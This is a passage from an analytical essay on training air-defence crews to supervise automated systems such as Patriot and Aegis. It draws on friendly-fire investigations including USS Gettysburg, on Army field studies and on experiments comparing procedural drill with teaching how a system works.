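With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate system can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose the software labels every real missile correctly and mislabels only one friendly sortie in 10,000 (an invented rate). It would then produce nine true missile labels and about four false ones:

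41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1 false labels

4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31% of missile labels wrong

The software would correctly identify 99.99% of friendly flights, yet nearly a third of the tracks it labeled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. A crew that knows this has a reason to double-check a track even when nothing about it looks odd. A few sentences of instruction could teach the point, but using it in an engagement is much harder because the crew must still decide which labels are false.

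The Science Board's recommendation to include surprises in training fits this problem, because crews who rehearsed only with correct labels would learn to accept every label. The recommendation came from experts who had studied the failures, but the public summary describes no trial in which crews who trained with surprises did better than crews who did not.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

More than 20 years later, an Aegis crew made a similar mistake with much newer equipment. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

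The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The report runs to 152 pages, according to Marine Corps Times, but the Navy removed many of the conclusions from the public version. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists three contributing causes: the cruiser and the rest of the carrier strike group had too few chances to train together, the group lacked cohesion, and people on the cruiser did not give "forceful backup". In the Navy, this means speaking up about a mistake until the person making it responds.

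Gettysburg had two main electronic means of recognising a friendly jet, and neither was reliable: identification friend or foe (IFF) and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Investigators found that Link 16 had been noticeably degraded for weeks, and Marine Corps Times reports that it went down for about three hours on the evening before the shots. The defence news site TWZ reports in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the IFF system failed intermittently in several ways, such as showing old replies or not matching replies with other tracking data.

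The crew in the combat information center changed over while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that IFF had malfunctioned, so the jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. The picture was made worse because the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, restoring it only shortly before the engagement, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. Some people on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

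The ship then identified the two jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. Accounts of the investigation do not establish whether a person or the software applied that label first. Either way, the automation had failed to mark the jets as friendly. The strike group also faced real threats that night and shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a U.S. official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

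The investigators concluded that, despite the faults, people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake but failed to provide the backup they were "trained on, and certified" to give, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The public accounts do not give the exact time the operators had to identify each jet.

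There was little time to correct the first mistake. Both shots came within about a minute, so someone would have had to order a stop in that time to save the second jet. A radio call of "Stop shooting at us" reached the strike group, but the battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the admiral, did not order a stop for almost five minutes. The investigators thought the strike group's admiral should have stepped in before the second shot.

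Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who once commanded Aegis cruisers, published a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. He relied on people he described as knowing parts of the story, so these details are his claims. He wrote that one operator received a correct IFF reply from the jet, but the ship lost the track when it reduced radar coverage for the helicopter, and the crew mistook the jet for a missile when it reappeared. Another operator identified the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but not aloud, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not persistently enough for anyone to act on it.

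If Eyer is right, at least two people had already diagnosed the error. The time was wasted because their diagnosis did not reach the person who could stop the missile. With more knowledge of the system, the second operator might have known that a button press could fail silently. But a simple drill would also have worked, in which the operator tells the captain aloud and repeats it until he answers.

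The best-known fact about the case is that the operators did not know IFF was failing, and it also supports both sides. Operators who know the system well are more likely to ask whether IFF is working before they treat an unknown track as hostile. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is an example of automation bias.

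But even an operator with an excellent understanding of IFF depended on the previous watch or the technicians to report that it had failed that night. According to TWZ, information about the faults was not passed properly up the chain of command, and a Navy officer said that key crew members had failed to carry out the steps that would have prevented the shots. Reporting a fault and handing over a watch are ordinary procedures that a crew can practise until they are automatic.

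The finding that the crew had been certified for the task they failed at is harder to reconcile with the case for drill. A crew can be certified, having passed the formal test, without being qualified, which means able to do the whole job, including abnormal cases. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that the operators were not adequately trained or proficient. Eyer claimed that Gettysburg had completed all its required training, but to a standard the Navy would once have failed. If so, the problem may have been a low pass mark rather than the course content.

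The strike group's problems also went beyond what any single crew knew. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, had returned to the Red Sea three or four days earlier and had not helped plan that day's strikes. One strike group official complained that their joint exercise before deployment had lasted only two days, and that they had worked through a list with no chance to try something else when something did not work. This is very close to the lack of experimentation that Hatano and Inagaki thought would keep learners at routine expertise. But the official wanted more time together as well as a different kind of exercise, and more time would have helped even a purely procedural course.

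The investigators still put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", but added that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and had started 15 training initiatives. If friendly fire becomes rarer, it will be hard to tell whether the training or the software changes were responsible.

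### Kuwait, 2026

In a more recent case, three U.S. F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the U.S. command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. Although that wording suggests a ground-based missile battery, it does not exclude a fighter, and the case probably does not involve an air-defence crew.

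Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have shot them down. By May, Air Force Times (2026) stated this as fact. However, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which lists losses up to at least September, attributes the loss of the three jets to friendly fire without naming a weapon. Unless an investigation shows that a crew was supervising an automated system, the case has no bearing on how to train such crews.

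### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators know how an incident ended, and this affects how they judge the people involved. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Volunteers who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Later reviews of many experiments have confirmed this hindsight bias, though the average effect is modest.

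The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against "the totality of information available" to him. The correct IFF reply or the doubtful radio call is easier to pick out in hindsight than it was that night, when nobody had all the information together and the ships had just faced real cruise missiles. Hindsight may also make a training gap look more obvious than it was. The British board could see that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado should have practised identifying false alarms because it already knew that the alarm was false.

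Investigations also lack a comparison group. Even if nine out of ten crews that shot down friendly aircraft had trained mainly through drill, this would not show that drill raised the risk if nine out of ten of all crews had trained that way. To learn whether the training made a difference, investigators would need to know how crews with other training handled similar tracks. USS Sides comes closest to such a comparison, but it was only one ship, it was under less pressure, and its captain's judgement may have had little to do with any course he had taken.

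The most serious gap is that investigators rarely hear about the errors that crews catch. Suppose one force's system mislabels 100 friendly aircraft in a war and its crews stop 98 of the engagements, while another force's system mislabels two and its crews stop neither. Each force loses two aircraft, so the accident reports could look much the same even though the first force's crews were far better at catching errors.

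The public findings on 2003 do not include how many other friendly aircraft Patriot mislabelled, or how often operators held fire as a result. Friendly aircraft accounted for two of 11 engagements, which is a very bad rate, but two out of 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Neither rate measures how well the crews caught errors. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet that night and did not fire at it. It is unclear from the public accounts whether an operator realised what it was or the ship held fire for some other reason.

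Friendly-fire inquiries also examine only one kind of mistake, firing when the crew should not have. Patriot crews trusted the system in all nine successful missile engagements, and no board of inquiry asked whether more sceptical crews would have hesitated in one of them. To count both kinds of error, investigators would have to search recordings of ordinary watches for wrong labels, including those the crew noticed and those that never led to a shot.

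## Observation of Patriot units and interviews with their crews

Accident boards examine crews that failed, but in 2004 a team from the Army Research Laboratory began studying how ordinary Patriot crews trained. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading documents from the inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns, interviewing people around Fort Bliss who knew the system well, and watching Patriot units train and operate. They briefed Major General Vane in October.

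Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that Vane wanted an explanation of how the air-defence branch had reached a point where the two incidents were almost inevitable, rather than another reconstruction of them. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for matching equipment to the people who use it.) The team traced the causes to long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training never covered it. The branch's culture also stressed "trusting the system without question", and the branch tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. The crews' ignorance of the system was therefore partly a result of the Army's failure to pass on what it already knew, which should be easier to correct than a lack of deep expertise.

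Hawley was not a neutral observer. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls working on Patriot from the late 1970s and writing a paper in 1992 that warned about relying on its automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a warrant officer from the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. His warning deserves more weight than an explanation written afterwards, because he gave it 11 years in advance. But since he had long expected such a failure, he may also have been quick to see its causes in whatever he observed. The team's two reports on training describe faults without counting them, so they are best read as expert testimony.

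### What a certified crew could do

Patriot soldiers worked through twelve numbered "tables", or groups of tasks, of increasing difficulty. Table VIII was the entry-level standard for a crew, and interviewees often said that passing it amounted to a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares agree, and think a crew that has passed Table VIII can handle an air battle in which things are what they appear to be but may have trouble otherwise. They identify Table VIII certification as the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry had criticised.

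Qualifications at the lower tables were also in doubt. Soldiers were supposed to leave the Army's operator course qualified at Table IV, but trainers in the units generally did not think they met that standard.

A certification programme written by one battalion, the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery (5-7 ADA), shows what the tables contained.

| Block | Tables | Deadline after joining the unit | Difficulty level of the air battle |
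|---|---|---|---|
| Basic skills, mostly individual | I–IV | 90 days | 5 |
| Intermediate skills, as a crew | V–VIII | 180 days | 11 |
| Advanced skills, as a crew | IX–XII | 270 days | 16 |

After that, soldiers continued with refresher training, professional reading and tactical seminars for as long as they stayed in the battalion.

Table I is mostly drills and maintenance checks, such as setting up the control station, starting the system and packing up to move. Table II covers the switches and the symbols on the display. Air battles first appear in Table III, at the four easiest levels.

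A crew had to perform seven tasks to pass Table VIII. Two were air battles, one against aircraft and one against ballistic missiles. The other five were choosing a site, moving, setting up, reloading missiles and running a command post. Table XII lists the same seven tasks, so the main difference between an intermediate and an advanced crew was the intensity of the battle it could fight.

Hawley and Mares call the programme an excellent structure for the training they want, because it moves from simple to complex work and tracks the progress of each soldier and crew. However, a more intense battle is not necessarily more ambiguous. A crew could fight many targets at once at level 16 without the system mislabelling any of them. None of the listed tasks requires finding a track that the system has misidentified, although the scenarios may have included such tracks.

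The two researchers worried more about time and quality. They thought 270 days was too short to produce experts, and they knew that evaluators in busy units might be tempted to bend the standard. Hawley and colleagues add that scoring separate tasks can hide incompetence at the whole job, because a trainee could meet every task standard in sequence and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. Much of the unit training they saw resembled free play, with crews running through a scenario without an expert watching closely and telling them what they had done wrong.

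### The 2005–06 train-up

The team then watched a unit prepare for a formal test of Post-Deployment Build 6, new Patriot software that the Army had developed to fix many of the problems that had appeared in 2003. Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006 the unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not reach their performance goals.

Hawley lists five faults in the training. The trainers concentrated on completing events and paid too little attention to what people could do afterward. They also neglected the air battle, the unit's main job in the test. The standards were too weak, the methods were wrong for the work, and crews got poor feedback.

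During the test, friendly-fire engagements like those of 2003 were still far too frequent, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. The Army Evaluation Center, which assessed the system, concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

This is the team's best evidence that completing a course does not make a crew competent. It is less useful for deciding what the course should have contained, because weak standards and poor feedback would undermine a course of drills as much as a course in how the system works. The Army was also using the test to try out a new battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information center of an Aegis ship, so crews were adjusting to more than new software. Without a second unit that learned the same system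 in a different way, nobody can say how many of the mistakes better training would have prevented.

Training can also be a convenient explanation for problems with other causes. Hawley reviewed some 20 years of Patriot assessments and found that people often dismissed operators' difficulties as isolated training issues to be fixed later. The Army never addressed most of them. If a display hides information a crew needs, for instance, more training on it may not help much.

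### Routine skill first, then surprises

Hawley and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2006, and Hawley and Mares turned it into advice for unit commanders in 2007. They divide training into a stage for routine expertise and a later stage for adaptive expertise.

In the routine stage, individuals first learn the concepts, the equipment and the basics of fighting an air battle, perhaps at a school. They then form what Hawley and Mares call novice crews, which practise ordinary battles until they have shown that they can fight them well.

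Hawley and Mares concede that this looks much like what the Army was already doing, but they want trainers to do it differently. Trainers should use an up-to-date analysis of the job to identify the critical decisions, then write events into each scenario that require those decisions. They should judge crews on whole battles of known difficulty as well as on separate tasks. A crew should move on when it meets the standard, however long that takes. After each exercise, an instructor with recent experience of the job should explain what went wrong and why, and the crew should practise the weak parts again.

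In the adaptive stage, trainers vary the scenarios and add unannounced abnormal events, which the Defense Science Board had also recommended. The crew has to notice when a battle is no longer ordinary and switch from automatic responses to deliberate thinking. Experts should give feedback immediately. Trainees also need to be allowed to fail. Hawley and colleagues believe that the Army's step-by-step method often protected trainees from mistakes they would have learned from.

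The team wants crews to stay intact through this stage, so that members learn one another's jobs and know when to step in. This is difficult because the Army moves people often. Hawley and Mares mention a possible substitute. In 1995 Grubb and colleagues found that training Army aircrews in coordination worked about as well as keeping the same people together. If the finding carries over to Patriot, units could rely on strong individual training plus practice in teamwork.

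Hawley and colleagues also wanted the Army to test the software to find the situations where it is unreliable, tell operators what they are, and train them in those situations. Operators could then trust the system under some conditions and check it more carefully under others. Hawley's team was not sure that even well-prepared operators could make this distinction in battle, and called for more research.

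Surprise is hard to sustain in training because trainees begin to recognise a scenario after about three uses, so a crew that ran one scenario a week would need about 17 new ones a year. Abnormal events can also become routine, a warning Hawley and colleagues take from Rasmussen. Once crews have rehearsed a fault a few times in training, they tend to treat it as a known problem with a known answer, instead of learning from it that a whole class of faults is possible.

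Suppose trainers add a friendly jet that the system labels as a missile. The jet levels off, which a missile would not do. On the first run the crew has to work out what is happening, but by the third it knows to veto the launch if a track levels off. Later, on duty, the same crew sees a false target that keeps descending as a missile would. The crew checks whether the track levels off, sees that it doesn't, and lets the system fire.

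The practice had some value, since the crew would now catch the mislabelled jet quickly, but the crew had learned this as another drill. To find out whether the crew had gained adaptive expertise, trainers would have to test it on a kind of error it had never practised.

The proposal is based on research into expertise and teamwork in other fields and on problems the team saw in Patriot units, not on a trial. Hawley and colleagues left open whether operators should learn first on a less automated system, where they would have to do more of the work themselves. They also doubted that most crews would become adaptive under existing conditions, given the time required, the quality of Army training and the motivation trainees would need.

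### Are drills wrong for air battles?

Hawley and Mares accept drills for some air-defence work, but they conclude that crew drills "are not a suitable training method for Air Defense Operations", that is, fighting the air battle. They blame a "crew drill mentality" that discourages problem solving and leads crews to operate the system without thinking. Hawley and colleagues say this mentality conveys that there is only one right way to do the job.

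Taken literally, the conclusion fits poorly with the rest of their proposal. Their adaptive stage depends on crews who have already practised the basics thoroughly, and the battalion programme they praise includes "ready for action" drills among its basic skills. There also seems to be little reason not to drill the short sequences in an engagement that hardly vary, such as sending an IFF query, checking the operating mode and working the control that stops a launch.

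The claim is more convincing if it applies to the whole engagement, because procedures cannot cover every case and a crew that expects them to may stop looking for anything outside them. On this reading, crews should drill the individual actions within an engagement and use varied scenarios to learn the judgement that connects them.

Even in this limited role, drills could do some harm if they got crews used to acting without thinking. Hawley and Mares blame the drill mentality for this habit, but they do not compare crews that had drilled for many hours with crews that had drilled for few, so they cannot show how large the effect is or whether later training can undo it.

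### What Patriot soldiers thought

In research for the U.S. Army Research Institute, published in 2019, Drzymala and colleagues asked Patriot soldiers what makes supervisory control go wrong. They interviewed 29 people, including 15 operators who averaged 2.9 years' experience on Patriot. Most of the others were trainers and evaluators, who averaged more than ten years. They also observed training sessions and the reviews that followed.

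The researchers wrote eight common problems from the scientific literature on separate cards. The soldiers ranked them by how much each could harm the mission, from 8 (most) to 1 (least). The scores below exclude three of the 29 soldiers, who were communications or launcher specialists.

| Problem | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 8 |
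| Failure to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 | 6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 | 7 |
| Fixing attention on one piece of information | 4.8 | 6 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 | 5 |
| Identifying a track when information conflicts | 3.8 | 4 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 1 |
| One operator doing two jobs | 2.8 | 1 |

At least half the soldiers ranked incomplete understanding of the system first. An operator might know, for example, which settings to change after a particular message but not how the change would affect the system's performance. Soldiers said they had learned much of what they knew about the system by studying on their own, especially on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. Learning to interpret what the system was doing took a good deal of training beyond certification. Hawley's interviewees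 had said something similar about Table VIII more than a decade earlier.

The researchers also asked each soldier which single skill would help most. Of the 31 answers, eight were about knowing how the system works and applying that knowledge, seven about critical or adaptive thinking, six about absorbing and remembering information, and four about thinking faster. As a group, then, these soldiers valued memory and speed as well as understanding.

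The crews ranked automation bias surprisingly low, given how prominent it was in the inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns. Most said the Army had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would never accept a firing recommendation without question. The training may have worked, but people can know about a bias and still have it, and a soldier who accepted a wrong label without checking would have no reason to remember the event as a mistake.

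The ranking may also understate soldiers' concern about automation bias. They had to place the eight problems in order, so a low score means only that they considered other problems worse. The problems also overlap. Drzymala and colleagues concluded from the interviews that a lack of underlying knowledge can cause automation bias, so a soldier who agreed might rank poor understanding first partly because it can lead to bias.

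Warrant officers, the branch's technical specialists, were more worried about automation bias than the other soldiers. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better are more likely to see how it could mislead an operator. If that is right, the soldiers least concerned about bias could be the most exposed to it. However, the warrant officers in the study also tended to work as trainers or evaluators, so they may have been more worried because they regularly watched other people make mistakes. The researchers warn that the groups were too small for meaningful statistical comparisons.

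Some of the soldiers' answers supported drill. Most did not consider track identification a problem as long as operators followed established procedures, partly because several people check each identification. Some also said that repeated exercises with many targets or interruptions helped keep operators from fixating on one thing. But when a procedure fails to expose an error, the crew that followed it may well believe that everything went correctly.

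Drzymala and colleagues measured opinions about training and performance. Those opinions help researchers decide what to test, especially since the experienced trainers had seen many crews at work. But none of these interviews can show who catches errors. To find out, researchers would have to measure what operators know, give them a set of correctly and incorrectly labelled tracks, and count how many errors they stop and how many real threats they wrongly let through.

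The researchers recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, which they thought would help more than further procedural training. They wanted crews to talk through scenarios away from the console, where they could discuss the indirect effects of an action without the pressure of a live exercise. They also recommended scoring how crews supervise the system. Evaluations usually scored outcomes, such as whether a crew destroyed the missile and protected friendly aircraft, but a crew that supervises poorly can still get a good outcome if the software happens to be right.

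### What the Army changed

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change since the shootdowns. It had increased oversight of engagement decisions. Training now included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees how to query the system to check its classifications.

Hawley was less satisfied with how the Army was training its crews. Most changes were additions to older courses, which had not become much longer. The Army had not adopted the new approaches researchers recommended, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient at fighting air battles.

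Mistakes like those of 2003 also continued in tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators met situations they had not seen or specifically trained for. One would expect this if crews had learned the 2003 incidents as new routines, as Hawley and colleagues had warned in 2006. But unfamiliar situations are harder for everyone, and Hawley does not give error rates for crews with different training, so the pattern does not prove that training was the cause.

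He had also become more pessimistic about what training could achieve. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, but that he was no longer sure what would count as adequate training for this work. One reason was that it is hard to stay vigilant, as Bainbridge had also described. If he is right, better courses might reduce missed errors but still leave too many.

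Patriot crews have since begun using new equipment, so Hawley's criticisms may not describe them today. The Army is introducing the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects radars and launchers that used to work separately. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, an Army news release published by DVIDS, reports that soldiers from the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery used IBCS against two manoeuvring cruise missiles in October 2025. The flight test, the last event in a longer operational test, showed that soldiers could use IBCS to engage real threats, but it did not test whether a crew can recognise a friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled.

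*Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, covers an assessment of three prototypes of a new radar in the second half of 2024. The radar will work with IBCS and Patriot missiles. It was unreliable and took too long to set up and pack away. The public report contains no findings on how well crews judged tracks or whether their training was adequate. The detailed results are in a classified report from April 2025, and DOT&E planned to classify its next report on the radar too, so outsiders may not learn how its crews perform.

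Hawley had also complained that the Pentagon fixed a system's requirements early and left most serious evaluation until it was too late to change the design. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a related problem in *Army Modernization* (2025). The Army had not fully applied leading development practices to its seven air- and missile-defence modernisation efforts. MeriTalk reported that only two used an iterative approach, in which developers repeatedly test and revise a product. GAO recommended that the Army adopt this approach, and the Defense Department agreed. If it lets crews try a system while its designers can still change it, the designers could remove some of the confusing behaviour that operators would otherwise have to be trained to work around.

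## Experiments comparing procedure training with system knowledge

Patriot soldiers believe that understanding the system matters most, and an experiment can test this belief. Researchers divide people who have never used a machine into two groups. One group learns procedures for running it, and the other learns how it works. Both groups then handle some faults they practised in training and some they have never seen. If understanding matters most, the second group should do at least as well on the practised faults and clearly better on the new ones.

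Most of these experiments date from the 1970s to 2010 and used simulated industrial plants or control panels. They are relevant to four things a weapon crew needs: speed on familiar faults, accuracy on new faults, retention after a delay, and performance under noise or extra work. A course that improves one of these can harm another.

Early experiments gave conflicting results. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) cites experiments by Crossman and Cooke in 1974 and by Shepherd and colleagues in 1977 in which people who had learned procedures did as well as or better than people who had learned the system's principles, even on new faults. But in 1988 Patrick and Haines compared people taught rules of thumb for diagnosis with people told a "technical story" about how the components worked. The two groups did equally well on familiar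 faults, but the group told the story did better on new ones.

### An imaginary weapon

One possible reason for the conflict is that some explanations of a system are more useful than others. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, studied how 40 people learned to operate a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. Half learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. The others learned how the device worked before learning the same procedures.

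The explanation, taken from the television series *Star Trek*, was that the panel controlled a starship's phasers, which are fictional energy weapons. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two energy stores, and a selector switch connected one store at a time to the phasers. Lights showed whether the booster and the main store were working. Once the participants given this explanation could answer every question in a quiz about it, they learned the same ten procedures as the rote group.

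The group with the explanation took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 seconds for the rote group. A week later, they responded correctly in 78% of trials, compared with 71% for the rote group, and took about 16 seconds rather than 19 to carry out the procedures they had been taught. Some of the procedures contained unnecessary steps. The group with the explanation skipped these at 48% of opportunities, and the rote group at 16%.

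Learning the explanation took about 19 minutes and saved about 13 minutes on the procedures, so it added about six minutes overall. If it had saved the same time on each further procedure, the total time saved would have matched the time spent learning it after about 15 procedures.

In a second experiment, ten other people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew how the device worked took an average of 7.4 actions to fire the phasers for the first time, using a method that required at least seven. Four of the five who did not know first found a different method that required only five actions, but they took an average of 26 actions to find it. They tried combinations of controls that could not have worked, and some suspected the experimenters of tricking them.

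After more practice, however, the two groups handled malfunctions in about the same number of actions. The second group had learned by trial and error what the first had inferred, but a missile crew cannot learn this way on a live system.

Kieras and Bovair concluded that an explanation helps when people can use it to infer what to do. The explanation can be quite shallow, and nobody in the experiment learned how an energy store worked inside. Some tasks need no explanation. Most people can make an overseas telephone call without knowing anything about the telephone network, because the procedure is short and familiar. In a follow-up report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that people were helped by information from which they could infer the exact steps, and that information about a device's overall function and general principles was not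 important.

This could explain why lessons on principles had not helped in some earlier experiments. It also suggests teaching Patriot crews how their software classifies tracks. An operator who knows that it does so partly by speed and height knows which figures to reread, whereas a lecture on radar physics might be of little use in an engagement.

People do not always use knowledge that would help them. In one malfunction, the phasers were broken but the light for the main energy store was on. Anyone who understood the device could infer that the store was working and that switching to the other one was pointless. A week after training, the group given the explanation got this right in only 11% of trials, compared with 21% for the rote group. Most people in both groups seem to have simplified the malfunction procedures into a single rule: if one store does not work, try the other.

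The explanation also seems to have encouraged one kind of mistake. The group that received it made fewer errors overall, 174 against the rote group's 300. But in about 49 cases, compared with about 15 in the rote group, its members wrongly concluded that the device could not work and never pressed the firing button. Kieras and Bovair acknowledged that a model of the device "can actually impair some aspects of performance".

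Both groups learned the procedures, so the experiment supports adding an explanation to drill. It does not show that an explanation can replace drill.

### Supervising a simulated spacecraft

Several later experiments used the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support. Its task is closer to supervisory control. Automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within safe limits. The operator watches them, diagnoses any fault, orders a repair and takes over by hand if necessary. As less important tasks, the operator also acknowledges alarms, some of them false, and records the level of the oxygen tank every three minutes.

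Sauer and colleagues trained 25 students and staff at the University of Hull, most of them engineers or chemists, for about six hours. They randomly assigned 13 people to procedure training and 12 to system training. Both groups practised the same faults and could consult the same fault-finding guide. Instructors told the procedure group to follow the guide. If anyone in that group asked how one part of the system affected another, the instructors repeated that following the procedures was the most efficient method. They asked the system group to predict the symptoms of each fault and explain what had happened, and they challenged wrong explanations.

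The test included new faults similar to the practised ones, such as a blocked oxygen valve after practice with a leaking one. It also included quite different failures, in which the control panel for the obvious remedy had broken down and nobody could repair it. For example, when the cooler and the temperature panel failed together, the operator could still cool the cabin by letting in cold nitrogen. These failures tested adaptive expertise fairly directly, because the guide's usual remedy would not work.

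The system group understood these panel failures much better, scoring an average of 2.6 out of 6, against 0.7 for the procedure group. But they were not much better at controlling the cabin. The figures below show the share of time the cabin's air was outside the safe limits in the first test, for the 17 people who later returned for a second test.

| Type of fault | Procedure group | System group |
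|---|---|---|
| Practised | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| New but similar | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Control panel failure | 13.3% | 12.4% |

This pattern would be expected if procedures help with familiar faults and understanding the system helps with new ones, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Over both tests, the first diagnosis was wrong for 14% of faults in the procedure group and 17% in the system group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

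The experiment had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers put the statistical power of its tests, meaning their chance of detecting the effects they were looking for, at between 12% and 52%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of training work equally well, although it counts against a very large advantage for either.

Sauer and colleagues also found that members of the system group switched more controllers to manual than they could manage and sometimes intervened without good reason, which may explain why their knowledge had not helped more. The researchers suspected overconfidence but had not measured it. If system training had the same effect on missile crews, they might veto engagements that the computer had got right.

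The first test had actually lasted three hours, with noise during the second hour, and the researchers left the effects of noise for a separate paper, which seems to be Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*. Over the full three hours, the system group did better at the main task of controlling the cabin, especially when faults were complex or less familiar. This advantage may have been too small to detect in one hour of data. But the two papers appear to describe the same people, and if so, the second is not an independent replication.

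### Drill against situation awareness

*Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, 2010) used CAMS to compare drill with two methods of teaching people to manage their attention. Forty Swiss students in technical subjects completed the experiment. All groups trained for the same total time and learned the same five faults.

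The drill group memorised the steps for each fault and then practised dealing with that fault five times. A second group had emphasis-shift training, in which learners concentrate on one part of a task at a time. This group practised each fault three times, alternating between keeping the cabin stable and finding the fault. The third group had the same training, plus training in situation awareness. The instructor froze the simulation, asked them about a reading, what it meant and what they should do next, and then discussed their answers.

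The experiment tests system knowledge only indirectly, because situation-awareness training is not a course in how a system works. However, trainees must interpret the system and predict what it will do, which drill does not require. The researchers tested everyone on the day of training and again after two and six weeks. The table gives the percentage of faults each group diagnosed wrongly.

| Faults and training | Same day | Two weeks | Six weeks |
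|---|---|---|---|
| Practised: drill | 22 | 51 | 33 |
| Practised: emphasis shift | 40 | 59 | 41 |
| Practised: emphasis shift and situation awareness | 50 | 57 | 52 |
| New: drill | 46 | 51 | 46 |
| New: emphasis shift | 39 | 51 | 39 |
| New: emphasis shift and situation awareness | 54 | 52 | 36 |

Drill was the best preparation for practised faults. On the day of training, the drill group also identified these faults faster, taking 223 seconds on average compared with 292 for the situation-awareness group. Some of this advantage probably came from practising each fault five times instead of three, but the advantage is fair because drill allowed more repetitions in the same total time.

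The evidence that situation-awareness training helped with new faults is much weaker. The group that had it did worst on new faults at first and outperformed the drill group only after six weeks. Even then, it made only slightly fewer errors than the group with emphasis-shift training alone, so the situation-awareness lessons may have added little. Each person met three new faults in that session, so the gap between 36% and 46% is about one extra correct diagnosis for every three people.

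The overall pattern, in which drill helped with practised faults and the other training with new ones, was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for speed but only at the looser 10% level for accuracy. Situation-awareness training did not improve scores on a test of situation awareness, but everyone scored poorly, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

Burkolter and colleagues suspected that beginners had found it too difficult to learn a procedure and interpret the whole system at once. They suggested postponing situation-awareness training until drill had made the main tasks familiar. Hawley and Mares proposed the same order for Patriot crews, but Burkolter's experiment did not test it.

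### After weeks or months

Eight months after the first test at Hull, 17 people returned for another. They had not used the simulator in between. The procedure group, which had been faster in the first test, was now slower. Its average time to identify a fault had risen from 92 to 131 seconds, while the system group's had risen from 109 to 113. Neither group had become significantly less accurate.

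Sauer and colleagues thought the procedure group might have needed more time to look things up in the guide, but they did not record how often anyone used it. If they were right, the group had forgotten its procedures but could still follow them from the guide. That may be good enough in a power station, but an air defender has no time to consult a manual during an engagement.

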